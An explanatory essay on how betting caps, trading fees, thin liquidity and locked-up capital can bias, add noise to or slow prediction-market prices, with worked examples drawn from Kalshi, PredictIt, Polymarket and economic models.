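# Do betting caps, fees and thin trading distort prediction markets on AI?

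## How prediction markets set prices and what limits them

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts on future events. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. It trades between 1 and 99 cents, and newspapers, investors and forecasters routinely quote the price as a probability, so 30 cents becomes "a 30% chance". Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, describe an early market on the University of Iowa's computer network that predicted the vote shares in the 1988 US presidential election better than opinion polls did.

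The two largest prediction markets today are Kalshi, an exchange with a US federal licence, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency. *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026) puts 2025 trading volume at $23.8 billion on Kalshi and over $27 billion on Polymarket. Volume overstates the money at risk because it counts each contract at its full $1 payout. Besides elections, inflation and sport, Kalshi lists contracts on AI, such as whether a company will release a named model before a given date.

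Traders correct a wrong price only if they can profit from it. Venues may cap each person's stake, charge fees and hold traders' money until the contract settles, and many contracts attract little trading. Any of these can keep better-informed people from moving the price.

### How a contract trades

Kalshi's contracts trade through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Bürgi and colleagues describe the order book on 7 May 2025 for a contract that would pay $1 if US consumer prices rose by more than 0.3% in April. The official figure was due six days later. A trader could buy "Yes" for 32 cents, or "No", which would pay $1 if inflation was 0.3% or lower, for 72 cents. No was available at 72 cents because someone else had offered 28 cents for Yes, and the two payments add up to the $1 that the winner collects.

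The best price for buying Yes was 32 cents and the best price for selling it was 28. The 4-cent gap is the spread. The person who posts an offer and waits is the maker, and the person who accepts it is the taker. Anyone can be a maker or a taker. A trader who wants Yes can accept the offer at 32 cents and be sure of the trade, or post a bid at 30 cents and risk that nobody accepts it.

Kalshi's rulebook says that the best-priced offers are filled first and, among equal prices, the oldest. It also requires both sides of a trade to put up their maximum loss in advance. That money stays locked up until the contract settles or the trader sells.

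Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell without moving the price much. In the inflation contract, $33.60 worth of Yes was on sale at 32 cents and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. A $50 purchase would have raised the price by a cent, but raising it another cent would have taken more than $3,000. Most Kalshi contracts are small. Bürgi and colleagues found that, among those that reached at least $1,000 in total trading, the median contract had $8,982 staked on it over its whole life, counting both sides.

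Kalshi's website displays the last traded price as a percentage. For this contract, it showed 28% when the midpoint of the spread was 30 cents and a buyer had to pay 32 cents, and any of the three could reasonably be reported as the market's price.

### Why a price can stand for a probability

If an event has a 45% chance of happening, a Yes contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth 45 cents on average. A trader who thinks the chance is 45% and finds Yes on sale at 32 cents expects to gain 13 cents per contract. The trader buys everything at 32 cents, then everything at 33, and has reason to continue until the cheapest remaining offer is close to 45. Someone who thinks the chance is only 20% has reason to buy No instead. Over time, traders with good information make money and can bet more, while those with bad information run out of money.

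Traders can profit from some pricing errors without predicting the event. If Yes and No together cost less than $1, a trader can buy both and collect a sure profit, which is the simplest form of arbitrage. In the inflation market they cost $1.04 together, so this trade would not have made a profit.

A betting cap limits how much one trader may stake on a contract. Suppose a venue with this same order book had a cap of $850. The trader who believes the probability is 45% spends $33.60 at 32 cents and the remaining $816.40 at 33 cents, then has to stop while there are still offers at 33 cents. The price has moved by one cent, and any further correction depends on other traders who share that opinion and haven't reached their own caps. With a cap of $3,500, the same trader could just about clear the offers at 33 cents.

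Fees work differently, because they make small corrections unprofitable for everyone. Kalshi's standard taker fee, in the schedule that Kalshi filed with its regulator in 2022, is

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent,

where C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars. On 100 contracts at 32 cents this comes to $1.53, which lowers the expected gain of the trader who believes in 45% from $13 to $11.47. That is still a good bet. A trader who believes in 33%, however, expects to gain $1 before the fee and to lose 53 cents after it, and leaves the price alone. The range of prices within which correcting an error costs more than it earns is the no-trade band.

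The fee in cents is highest for contracts priced at 50 cents, but as a share of the stake it is highest for the cheapest contracts. It is 3.5% of the stake at 50 cents and 6.65% at 5 cents. Fees may also explain part of the price differences between markets. Gerlacher and Cohen report a calculation by the statistician Harry Crane that differences in fees caused Kamala Harris's odds in the 2024 election to range from about 46% to 52% across four markets.

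Makers face a risk of their own, which is losing money to better-informed traders. Gerlacher and Cohen give the example of a trader whose offer on a basketball game is still open when news breaks that a star player is injured. Whoever reads the news first accepts the outdated offer, at the maker's expense. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces the standard account of this problem to a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom, in which the spread compensates dealers for sometimes trading with people who know more than they do. On that account, makers should demand wide spreads wherever a few people may hold decisive private information.

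An AI company's staff know a model's release date before anyone else. Kalshi's rulebook bars anyone with access to material non-public information about an event, or with influence over its outcome, from trading contracts on that event. The rule protects market makers and ordinary traders, but it also excludes the people best placed to correct the price of a model-release contract.

### How researchers judge past prices

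A single outcome can't show that a price was wrong, because events with a 30% chance do happen. Researchers therefore collect many settled contracts and check their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities implied by prices match how often the events happen. Of contracts priced at 70 cents, 70% should pay out. Researchers often summarize calibration with a slope fitted to past prices and outcomes. A slope of 1 means that prices matched how often events happened, a slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means that they were too extreme.

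The most common departure is the favourite-longshot bias, in which traders price unlikely outcomes too high and likely ones too low. Bürgi and colleagues found it on Kalshi, where buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money.

Calibration alone is a weak test. A forecaster who gives every candidate in a ten-way race a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

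- the event happens: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- it does not happen: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

If such events do happen 70% of the time, the average is 0.21. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

### Caps and fees at the main venues

American betting caps come more from the legal position of the early markets than from any theory of prices. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts as derivatives, and an exchange that offers them normally needs its licence. PredictIt, a political market set up by Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, had no licence. It relied on a 2014 "no-action" letter, in which CFTC staff promised not to pursue it as long as it stayed a small, not-for-profit market for educational purposes. To keep the market small enough to exempt, the letter limited each contract to 5,000 traders, who could each stake up to $850.

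Both limits have since changed. The CFTC withdrew the letter in August 2022, and PredictIt went to court. On 14 July 2025 the CFTC issued an amended letter that removed the 5,000-trader limit and tied the maximum stake to the legal limit on individual contributions to a political campaign, currently $3,500. Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Says It Can Expand Political Trades With CFTC Deal* (2025) confirms both changes, and InGame, a gambling-industry news site, reported that PredictIt had announced a relaunch under the new rules.

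Counsel for PredictIt argued that newcomers could not enter popular contracts once these were full, so the contracts became illiquid and stopped trading at market prices. Counsel was not neutral, but the CFTC accepted the point about the number of traders. It kept a cap on stakes so that the market would stay "small-scale". PredictIt's operator also obtained registration as a full exchange in September 2025, according to *‘Cadillac’ PredictIt Rejoins Prediction Market Fray, Promises New Markets* (James, 2025).

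Bürgi and colleagues write that Kalshi's licence allows it to operate without stake limits, while other scholars describe the exchange as constraining positions. Both descriptions have a basis, because the licence imposed no cap like PredictIt's but Kalshi set its own limits. Its *Rulebook Amendment Regarding Position Limits* (2023) quotes a rule that set a $25,000 limit on every contract. That year Kalshi also proposed higher limits for contracts on control of Congress, of $125,000 for an individual and $250,000 for one with a demonstrated need to hedge.

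In a November 2024 filing, Kalshi (2024) replaced the limits on a long list of contracts with "position accountability levels". Traders may exceed these levels, but they must explain their positions to Kalshi's compliance staff if asked, and must stop adding to them or reduce them if told to. Kalshi argued that the change would leave prices "undistorted by position limits". Its rulebook still allows Kalshi to set hard limits on any contract, with an exemption for designated market makers. Bürgi and colleagues' data run from 2021 to April 2025, so much of the trading they studied took place under hard limits, though these were far looser than PredictIt's.

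For nearly all contracts in the 2024 filing, including those on new language models and on which company has the top-ranked one, the level is 25,000 contracts per trader for each strike (a particular date or threshold). Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE*, the terms for its contract on AI model releases, gives the level as $25,000 instead. The difference matters for unlikely events, whose contracts have low prices. At 10 cents each, $25,000 buys 250,000 contracts, ten times the level in the filing.

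The official purpose of limits on a licensed exchange is to reduce the threat of manipulation and of congestion, in which large positions disrupt orderly trading. Critics reply that caps also let pricing mistakes persist. Chougule, Pidot and Sia (2023), in *Coalition for Political Forecasting response to CFTC’s request for public comments*, argued that PredictIt's limits stopped better-informed traders from correcting small speculators' errors after the 2020 election. Their organisation campaigns for looser rules on political betting.

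Polymarket charged no fees for most of its history. According to Oddpool, a site that follows prediction markets, it introduced general fees on 30 March 2026, with different rates for eleven categories of contract. Prediction Hunt's *Polymarket Fees 2026* lists a peak taker fee of 1.00% for technology and politics and no fee for makers. Polymarket's separate exchange for Americans has its own *Trading Fee Schedule*.

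Manifold is a play-money market, where users trade with points they cannot cash out. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading. The site combines these probabilities into a community forecast and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known.

| Venue | Money | Cap per trader | Trading fees | Who may trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | Real | Stake limits (Bürgi and colleagues, 2026) | None | The public |
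| PredictIt | Real | $3,500 per contract (CFTC, July 2025) | 10% of profits (James, September 2025) | The public, in unlimited numbers since 2025 |
| Kalshi | Real | On most contracts a review level of 25,000 contracts, not a fixed cap (Kalshi, November 2024) | Takers: 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract; makers on some markets: a quarter of that (Oddpool, 2026) | Adults over 18; insiders barred |
| Polymarket, crypto exchange | Real, in cryptocurrency | No fixed cap | Takers: up to 1.00% in technology and politics; makers: none (Prediction Hunt, March 2026) | Traders outside the US |
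| Polymarket US | Real | Rulebook provides for limits and accountability levels | Takers pay 0.10% of the purchase price; makers receive 0.10% (Polymarket US, April 2026) | Traders in the US |
| Manifold | Play money | No cash at stake | No cash at stake | Anyone who registers |

Interest matters too, because a contract on a distant event ties up its buyer's money for years. As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, and it can change the rate at any time. Only users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 qualify.

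### Biased, noisy or slow

Whether such rules distort prices is really three questions, and they call for different evidence.

A price is biased if it is off in the same direction across many similar contracts. If only 4% of contracts trading at 10 cents pay out, that price is too high, and averaging over days or markets won't remove the bias. A cap would bias prices if it mainly kept out money from one side, such as money from the few wealthy traders willing to bet against a popular longshot.

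Noise is error in both directions that cancels out on average. The inflation contract could have traded at 28 or 32 cents within the same minute without any news. In a thin market, one impatient buyer can move the price further than that. Averaging the price over several days removes much of this error, so noise misleads someone who quotes today's price more than someone who follows the price for a month.

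A slow price reaches the right level late. Some delay arises even without caps or fees. Aldridge describes another 1985 model, by Kyle, in which an informed trader hides among uninformed ones and the market maker can infer the information only from the total flow of orders. A cap may add to the delay if the price isn't corrected until enough small traders have noticed the error. To detect such delays, researchers have to follow prices through the hours and days after a piece of news.

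Contracts on model releases can settle within months, so researchers can quickly build up a record of outcomes to test for bias. But a contract on whether artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2030 yields only one outcome, years from now.

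## What a cap on stakes does to a price in theory

Under a betting cap, a trader who is almost certain can stake no more than one who only mildly agrees. In economists' models, when everyone's stake is limited, the resulting price can differ from both the traders' average belief and the probability that the evidence supports.

### The price when everyone stakes the same amount

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analysed the simplest case. Every trader has the same sum to bet, takes the price as given and is risk-neutral, caring only about expected winnings. Traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies bet the whole sum on Yes, and those who think it is less likely bet it all on No.

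Suppose each trader stakes $850 and Yes costs 10 cents. Each Yes buyer gets 8,500 contracts, while each No buyer, paying 90 cents, gets only 944. Every Yes contract needs a No contract on the other side, so the market balances only if there are nine No buyers for each Yes buyer. A price of 10 cents therefore means that 10% of traders put the chance above 10% and the other 90% put it below. In general, the price settles at the value p where a share p of traders put the chance above p and the rest put it below.

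The price doesn't show how far above or below it those beliefs lie. At 10 cents, the 90% who bet on No might all think the event impossible, while the rest put its chance barely above 10%. The average belief would then be about 1%. Or the No buyers might all put the chance just under 10% while the Yes buyers are certain, which gives an average of about 19%. Manski showed that the average can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p²:

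- at 10 cents, between 1% and 19%
- at 50 cents, between 25% and 75%
- at 90 cents, between 81% and 99%

These limits come from extreme patterns of belief, and Manski advised caution in applying them to real markets. The result still holds under some changes to the assumptions. If traders have different budgets, the rule applies to dollars instead of people, so the price equals the share of money held by traders whose beliefs are above it. The price also stays the same if traders treat it as evidence and move their beliefs part of the way towards it.

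An early objection, in Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), was that supporters of prediction markets had never said the price was the average belief, only that it was a good predictor of the event, which Manski had not disputed. This is a fair reply where enough contracts have settled to check the predictions. For a one-off event decades away, there are no settled contracts, so anyone who reads the price as a probability has to rely on an account of how traders set it.

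### When the price matches the average belief

In Manski's model, someone who puts the chance at 34% bets as much on a 33-cent contract as someone who is certain. Most people would bet more the more they disagreed with the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, therefore gave traders a dislike of risk. In their basic case, traders have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. The number of contracts such a trader wants is

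wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price)),

where a negative number means betting on No. If wealth is unrelated to belief, these demands cancel out when the price equals the average belief. If it is related, the price is an average in which each belief counts in proportion to its holder's wealth.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who called Manski's model a "worst-case scenario", then modeled traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief, except when traders were risk-neutral. They also applied their models to the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and polls found that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. The average belief they inferred was between 54% and 59% under every combination of assumptions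 they tried.

*Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that logarithmic utility is the only kind for which the price equals the average belief for every distribution of beliefs. When beliefs are spread symmetrically around their average, traders who are bolder than those with logarithmic utility produce a favourite-longshot bias, and more cautious traders produce the reverse.

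A tight cap weakens this defence of prices. With a limit of $850, a trader who wants to bet $900 and one who wants to bet $20,000 both bet $850. If nearly everyone bets the maximum, stakes become equal and Manski's result holds again, however cautious the traders are. Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves warned that prices may forecast less well when they are close to 0 or $1, when beliefs are especially dispersed or when something constrains trading volume. A contract on a disputed AI breakthrough, priced near 0 and traded under a tight cap, would meet all three conditions.

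### Why capped prices underreact to news

In *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs in Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) asked how a price responds to evidence when stakes are limited. They based their model on the Iowa Electronic Markets, where nobody could invest more than $500. The traders in the model start with different opinions but agree on what any piece of evidence means.

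They illustrate the result with a football final between Italy and Denmark, in which traders believe more strongly in Italy the further south they live. Those south of some line spend all they are allowed on Italy, and those north of it spend all they are allowed on Denmark. If news then favours Italy, Italy contracts become more expensive, so each southerner can afford fewer of them, while each northerner can afford more of the cheaper Denmark contracts. The number of contracts on each side must match, so some northerners must switch to Italy, and they will do so only if an Italy contract still costs less than they think it is worth. The price therefore rises by less than the news justifies.

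A market of 100 risk-neutral traders illustrates the size of the effect. Each trader has $850, and their estimates of an event's probability are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The price starts at 50 cents. Then evidence arrives that was four times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies everyone's odds by four. An outside observer who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to 4 to 1, which is 80%.

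The price can't reach 80 cents. At that price, the 50 traders who started above 50% would buy Yes, and their $42,500 would buy 53,125 contracts. The other 50 traders would have the same amount of money, which would buy 212,500 No contracts at 20 cents. The two sides balance only at 67 cents, where a trader who started at 33% is undecided. Two-thirds of the money is then on Yes and one-third on No, and each side buys 85,000 contracts.

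With evenly spread opinions, the odds implied by the price are always the square root of the evidence ratio:

| Evidence (for : against) | Observer who started at 50% | Price with limited stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 81 | 1.2% | 10 cents |
| 1 : 4 | 20% | 33 cents |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 50 cents |
| 4 : 1 | 80% | 67 cents |
| 81 : 1 | 98.8% | 90 cents |

This is a favourite-longshot bias, and a severe one. If the observer's probabilities were correct, the calibration slope would be 2.

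The bias shrinks when traders agree more. If half of them had started with beliefs between 43% and 57%, and the rest had been spread more thinly on either side, the same 4-to-1 evidence would have moved the price to 75 cents. A cap on stakes should therefore distort prices most on questions where traders disagree widely.

In a later version, *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) showed that prices can underreact even without a cap if people take more risk as they become wealthier. In the 4-to-1 example, traders with logarithmic utility, evenly spread opinions and no limit on their bets would take the price to 72 cents. By that comparison, limited stakes account for about 5 cents of the 13-cent shortfall from 80, and the traders' disagreement accounts for the rest. Later news tends to undo part of the initial underreaction,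 so the price keeps drifting in the direction it first moved, which a researcher would see as slow adjustment.

Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the effect disappears if the cap restricts the number of contracts instead of the amount of money. Suppose each trader may hold 1,000 contracts. At 80 cents, the 50 most optimistic traders buy 1,000 Yes contracts each, the other 50 buy 1,000 No contracts each, and the market balances at the observer's probability. On this argument, a level stated in contracts, like the one in Kalshi's 2024 filing, is a better design than PredictIt's dollar limit.

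### One informed trader among a hundred

In the examples so far, everyone sees the evidence. But people who argue against caps often have in mind a case where one person knows something the others don't.

Take the same 100 traders, with $850 each and opinions spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and leave out the public evidence. The price is 50 cents. A newcomer arrives who has good reason to put the chance at 80%. The price equals the share of all the money that is on Yes, so if the newcomer stakes W dollars on Yes, it settles at

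p = (85,000 + W) / (170,000 + W)

for as long as the result is no higher than 80 cents.

| Newcomer's stake | Price | Newcomer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $850 | 50.2 cents | $503 |
| $3,500 | 51.0 cents | $1,989 |
| $85,000 | 66.7 cents | $17,000 |
| $255,000 | 80.0 cents | $0 |

Under PredictIt's old limit of $850, the newcomer's bet has an expected return of 59% but barely moves the price. Under the present limit of $3,500, it moves the price by one cent if the other traders keep to $850. If they all raise their stakes to $3,500 as well, the price returns to 50.2 cents, because only the newcomer's share of the money matters. Raising a cap therefore improves the price only if informed traders raise their stakes more than everyone else does.

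A cap does much less harm when many people have the information. Three hundred informed traders with $850 each move the price to 80 cents, just as one trader with $255,000 does. PredictIt's former limit of 5,000 traders per contract made it harder for enough informed traders to join. A cap also does less harm when there are fewer uninformed traders. If there were five of them instead of a hundred, the newcomer's $850 would move the price to 54.5 cents.

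The example assumes that everyone trades once, at a single price, and that nobody learns anything from the newcomer's bet. In a real order book, $850 can temporarily move the price more than it does in the example, because most of the people who would bet against the newcomer haven't posted offers. The example also assumes that traders are risk-neutral and ignore their own effect on the price. The last assumption matters for the largest stake, because a newcomer who pushes the price to 80 cents pays exactly what the contracts are worth and earns nothing. A newcomer who accounted for this effect would stop at $85,000, where the expected profit is highest. Competition among several informed traders would push the price closer to 80 cents. So would an order book, where the newcomer buys the cheapest offers first and pays 79 cents only for the last contracts.

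### Why a cap can help

The formula also applies when the newcomer is wrong. Suppose the true chance is 50%, so the original price was exactly right, but the newcomer believes it is 80%. A stake of $85,000 creates an error of 16.7 cents, while a cap of $850 limits the error to 0.2 cents.

A manipulator may want to move the price even at a loss, for example to make a candidate look stronger than they are. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) mentions speculation that someone bet heavily on Mitt Romney in the 2012 US presidential election to keep Romney's price from plummeting. With a cap of $850, such a person would have to recruit many accomplices.

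The usual reply is that manipulation attracts its own correction, because anyone who bets heavily on the wrong side is offering money to people who know better. Siemroth describes a 2009 model by Hanson and Oprea in which informed traders respond to a known manipulator by seeking more precise information, which makes the market more accurate on average. That model has no budget limits, and a cap would restrict the informed traders as well as the manipulator. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) accepts that manipulators can improve accuracy in this way, but adds that correction requires informed traders who are willing to trade. A distortion can last where few of them oppose it.

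The correction may also fail if traders treat the distorted price as new information. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a large, biased trader among others who partly follow the market price. The large trader's bet can change the others' beliefs and lead some of them to bet the same way. According to the paper, much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from venues with strict limits, such as Iowa and PredictIt, whereas newer platforms allow some traders positions worth millions of dollars. The accuracy of capped markets may therefore not carry over to uncapped ones.

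Small stakes may also keep the price closer to the true chance when people bet repeatedly. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated two traders who bet against each other 100,000 times on an event with a true chance of 60%. One always believed the chance was 30%, and the other 80%. When both bet the amount that maximized their expected logarithmic utility, the more accurate trader ended up with all the money and the price settled at 80 cents. When both bet only a hundredth of that, both kept some of their money and the price averaged about 60 cents.

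This is better evidence for small bets than for caps. The traders in the simulation risked a small fraction of their own wealth, whereas $850 may be trivial for one person and a month's savings for another. The simulated traders also couldn't learn from the 100,000 outcomes, although real people would. The result has little bearing on an event that will happen once or not at all.

### Whether wealth goes with knowledge

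A cap on stakes makes traders' influence on the price more equal. Without one, traders with more money to bet have more influence, and whether that makes the price more accurate depends on whether they know more than other traders.

He and Treich give a formula for this under logarithmic utility. The price equals the average belief plus the covariance of belief and wealth (a measure of how far the two rise together) divided by average wealth. Suppose half the traders have $1,000 and believe the chance is 40%, and half have $3,000 and believe it is 60%. The average belief is 50%, but the price is 55 cents. A cap low enough to limit both groups would equalize their stakes and return the price to 50 cents. That would make the price less accurate if the true chance is 60% and more accurate if it is 40%.

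Siemroth argues that richer traders will usually know more, because they have a stronger reason to find out. In his model, traders begin with an opinion and can put effort into gathering evidence. This takes the same effort whatever the stake, so it is more worthwhile for someone betting a large sum. Research costing $2,000 would be a poor investment for the newcomer in the earlier example if limited to a stake of $850, with expected winnings of only $503, but a good one if able to stake $85,000. A cap may therefore reduce how much information traders gather, as well as how much weight the price gives to the information they have.

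Siemroth's numerical examples suggest that the size of traders' budgets could matter a great deal. In one example, opinions cluster around 50% and the event happens. The price is 50 cents without any research, 51 cents with small budgets, and 87 cents with budgets ten times as large. In another, opinions cluster around 10% and the event happens, and the same increase in budgets raises the price from 20 to 44 cents. The size of these effects depends on the assumed cost and quality of evidence, and nobody has measured either for a real market.

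According to Siemroth, the argument fails if the small bettors start with opinions so much better that the large bettors' research can't make up the difference. Giving more weight to large bettors then makes the price worse. He thinks this is unlikely to last, because accurate traders gain money and inaccurate ones lose it. But that process needs many settled bets, and people can bet with fortunes they made elsewhere. Someone who became rich in cryptocurrency or software has no proven skill in predicting elections, and may have strong views on AI.

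Crane and Strumpf (2026) make the most recent case against caps along these lines in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. In their model, a one-sided crowd biases the price only if traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each trader commits, depend on which side they favour. Traders who bet for profit can therefore keep the price accurate among thousands of partisans if they supply most of the money. They argue that PredictIt's $850 limit prevented this by keeping the profit-seeking traders' share of the money close to their share of the crowd.

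Trading records from Kalshi give mixed evidence on whether people who stake more money are better informed. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi's most active traders paid close to fair prices in the 2024 presidential market, but that is a single outcome. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers many political contracts on Kalshi, found that larger positions were associated with less accurate prices. Both findings can be true, because people who make thousands of trades may have little in common with people who make one enormous trade, though a cap on total stakes restricts both groups.

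## What fees and locked-up money do to a price in theory

A cap limits how much a trader can stake, while fees and long waits affect whether they bet at all. A trader may leave a wrong price alone because of the fee, or because the same money would earn more in a savings account.

### Fees in a market that would otherwise be accurate

*On Prices and Returns in Commercial Prediction Markets* (Whelan, 2023) isolates the effect of fees by starting from a market where the price equals the true probability when there are no fees. It assumes that traders have logarithmic utility, that their wealth is unrelated to their opinions, and that those opinions lie symmetrically around the true probability.

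Suppose each side then pays a flat fee of 1 cent per contract. At a price of 50 cents, Yes and No each cost 51 cents in total, so anyone who puts the chance between 49% and 51% doesn't trade. These people's estimates are the closest to the truth. The price stays at 50 cents without them because the remaining traders are wrong in both directions and their errors cancel. Whelan warns that real opinions may not balance so neatly once the most accurate people have left.

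Even in the model, a fee affects the two sides unequally when the price is far from 50 cents. When Yes costs 10 cents, a 1-cent fee adds 10% to its cost but only about 1% to the cost of No. For the same gap between belief and price, traders then buy 16% fewer Yes contracts than No contracts. The price of Yes has to fall slightly below the true probability to balance demand for the two.

A commission on winnings has a similar effect for a different reason. A Yes contract bought at 5 cents can win 95 cents, so a 7% commission takes up to 6.65 cents. A No contract bought at 95 cents can win 5 cents, so the same commission takes at most 0.35 cents. The commission therefore discourages more people from buying Yes than from buying No, and the price of Yes falls.

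Whelan wrote in the abstract of an earlier version, *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (2023), that equal trading fees, unlike fees on winnings, keep the price at the true probability. That is a good approximation for most prices, but Whelan's calculations show small gaps between the price and the true probability near $0 and $1. They also show that a 7% commission on winnings distorts prices slightly less than Kalshi's fee formula, which raises about the same revenue.

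The table below applies Whelan's equations to an event with a true probability of 5%, assuming traders' estimates are spread evenly from about 0.25% to 9.75%. All four fees would raise roughly the same revenue across contracts of all prices.

| Fee | Price of Yes | Yes buyers' average loss | No buyers' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per contract | 4.6 cents | 11% | 1.4% |
| Kalshi's formula, paid by both sides | 4.9 cents | 3.6% | 0.5% |
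| 7% of winnings | 4.9 cents | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| 2% of the purchase price | 5.5 cents | 11% | 1.4% |

Buyers of the unlikely outcome lose the largest share of their money under every fee formula. If the price is close to the true probability, each side loses roughly the fee on average, and a fee of a given size is a much bigger share of a 5-cent purchase than of a 95-cent one.

A fee of 2% of the purchase price adds only a tenth of a cent to the cost of a 5-cent Yes contract, but almost 2 cents to the cost of No. People will therefore buy No only at a lower price, which raises the price of Yes. The Yes buyer ends up paying 5.6 cents in total, the same as under the flat fee.

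Buyers of Kalshi's cheapest contracts lost 60% or more, far more than in the model. Kalshi's fee formula would also make longshots slightly too cheap before fees, but they are actually too expensive. Something other than this fee must explain most of the bias.

### What one trade costs

Kalshi's formula gives a fee of 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and 0.33 cents on a 5-cent contract. Someone who buys No at 95 cents also pays 0.33 cents, which is only 0.35% of the stake but 6.65% of the 5 cents the trader could win. If the true probability is 50%, a taker can expect to profit from correcting the price only when it is below 48.3 cents or above 51.7 cents.

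These figures assume that the trader holds the contract until it settles, and Kalshi charges no settlement fee. A taker who sells early pays a second trading fee, so buying and selling at 50 cents costs 3.5 cents per contract, plus the spread. Small orders cost proportionally more because Kalshi rounds fees up. The fee on a single 5-cent contract is one cent, or 20% of the stake, but the rounding hardly matters on a $50 order.

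Kalshi charges makers, who post offers and wait, lower fees than takers or none, so makers can profit from correcting smaller pricing errors. In Whelan's model both sides pay the full formula fee, so it overstates the current cost of trading on Kalshi.

A flat fee is a much larger share of the price of a cheap contract. Robinhood, a stockbroker, charges 2 cents per contract, according to InGame, and Sleeper's *Fee Disclosure* gives the same total for trading on Kalshi through Sleeper, a fantasy-sports company. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees* lists FanDuel Predicts' fee as 2% of the potential payout, which also comes to 2 cents. A buyer who pays a 2-cent fee on a 5-cent Yes contract needs the chance to be above 7% to expect a profit. Someone who buys No for 97 cents, including the fee, needs it to be below 3%. Anyone who puts the chance between 3% and 7% has no reason to trade.

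PredictIt's charges can make a correct bet lose money. On top of its 10% fee on profits, Prediction Hunt lists a 5% fee on withdrawals. Suppose a trader deposits 95 cents, buys No and wins:

- PredictIt takes half a cent of the 5-cent profit, which leaves 99.5 cents.
- Withdrawing that sum costs another 5 cents.
- The trader receives 94.5 cents, half a cent less than the original stake.

A 5-cent price for an impossible event can therefore persist, because nobody gains by bringing in new money to correct it. The withdrawal fee matters less to someone whose money is already on PredictIt, since they will eventually pay it whatever they bet on. Before that fee, their winning bet turns 95 cents into 99.5. A trader who makes many bets between withdrawals can also spread the fee across them. The same fees can wipe out the profit from arbitrage between related PredictIt contracts.

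### The cost of waiting

A winning contract pays $1 however long its owner has waited. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who can pay 50 cents for a contract worth 60. The expected gain is 20% of the stake, which is excellent if the contract settles tomorrow. If it settles in five years, a bond yielding 4% a year would earn almost 22% over the same period, with far less risk.

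This limit applies even to a trader who is certain that an event will not happen within four years. No will pay that trader $1, but 85.5 cents in a safe asset earning 4% a year would also grow to $1 by then, so the trader will pay at most 85.5 cents for No. The price of Yes can therefore stay at 14.5 cents even if everyone who understands the question knows that the event is impossible.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out which traders stay out of such a market. Let b be the amount to which $1 would grow elsewhere by the settlement date, which is about 1.17 after four years at 4%. A trader who puts the chance at q will buy Yes only if its price is below

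q / b,

and will buy No only if the price of Yes is above

1 − (1 − q) / b.

For a true probability of 50%, the no-trade band runs from about 43 to 57 cents. The band is always 1 − 1/b, or 14.5 cents, wide, but its position depends on the probability. For an event with a 5% chance, it runs from 4.3 to 18.8 cents, so an informed trader would correct a price 1 cent too low but might ignore one 13 cents too high.

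Being able to sell before settlement does little to improve a trader's return. In the example of the impossible event, Yes trades at 14.5 cents with four years to go. After one year, traders who require 4% a year will pay 88.9 cents for No. Someone who bought No at 85.5 cents and sells now has made 4%, the same as in the safe asset. They can profit faster only if someone else pushes the price of Yes down sooner, and nobody has a financial reason to do so. Yes therefore falls gradually from 14.5 cents towards zero as the deadline approaches, so a slow decline in the price of a long-dated contract is weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

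The result depends on what the money could earn elsewhere. Maresca's 4% reflects recent yields on short-term US government debt, but idle cash may earn less. In November 2026, Interactive Brokers' *Interest Rates* showed the broker paying 2.96% on $80,000 of cash in a large account and nothing on $5,000 in a small one. At 3% a year, a Yes price of up to 11.2 cents could go uncorrected for four years. At 10%, roughly the long-run average return on US shares, the limit rises to 31.7 cents. That limit is probably too high for most investors, because part of the return on shares is compensation for risk.

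### What interest on positions fixes

Exchanges can reduce the price distortion from locked-up money by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 at 4.05% a year and now pays 3.50%. Polymarket pays 4.00% on positions in certain markets and says it does this to keep "long-term pricing accurate".

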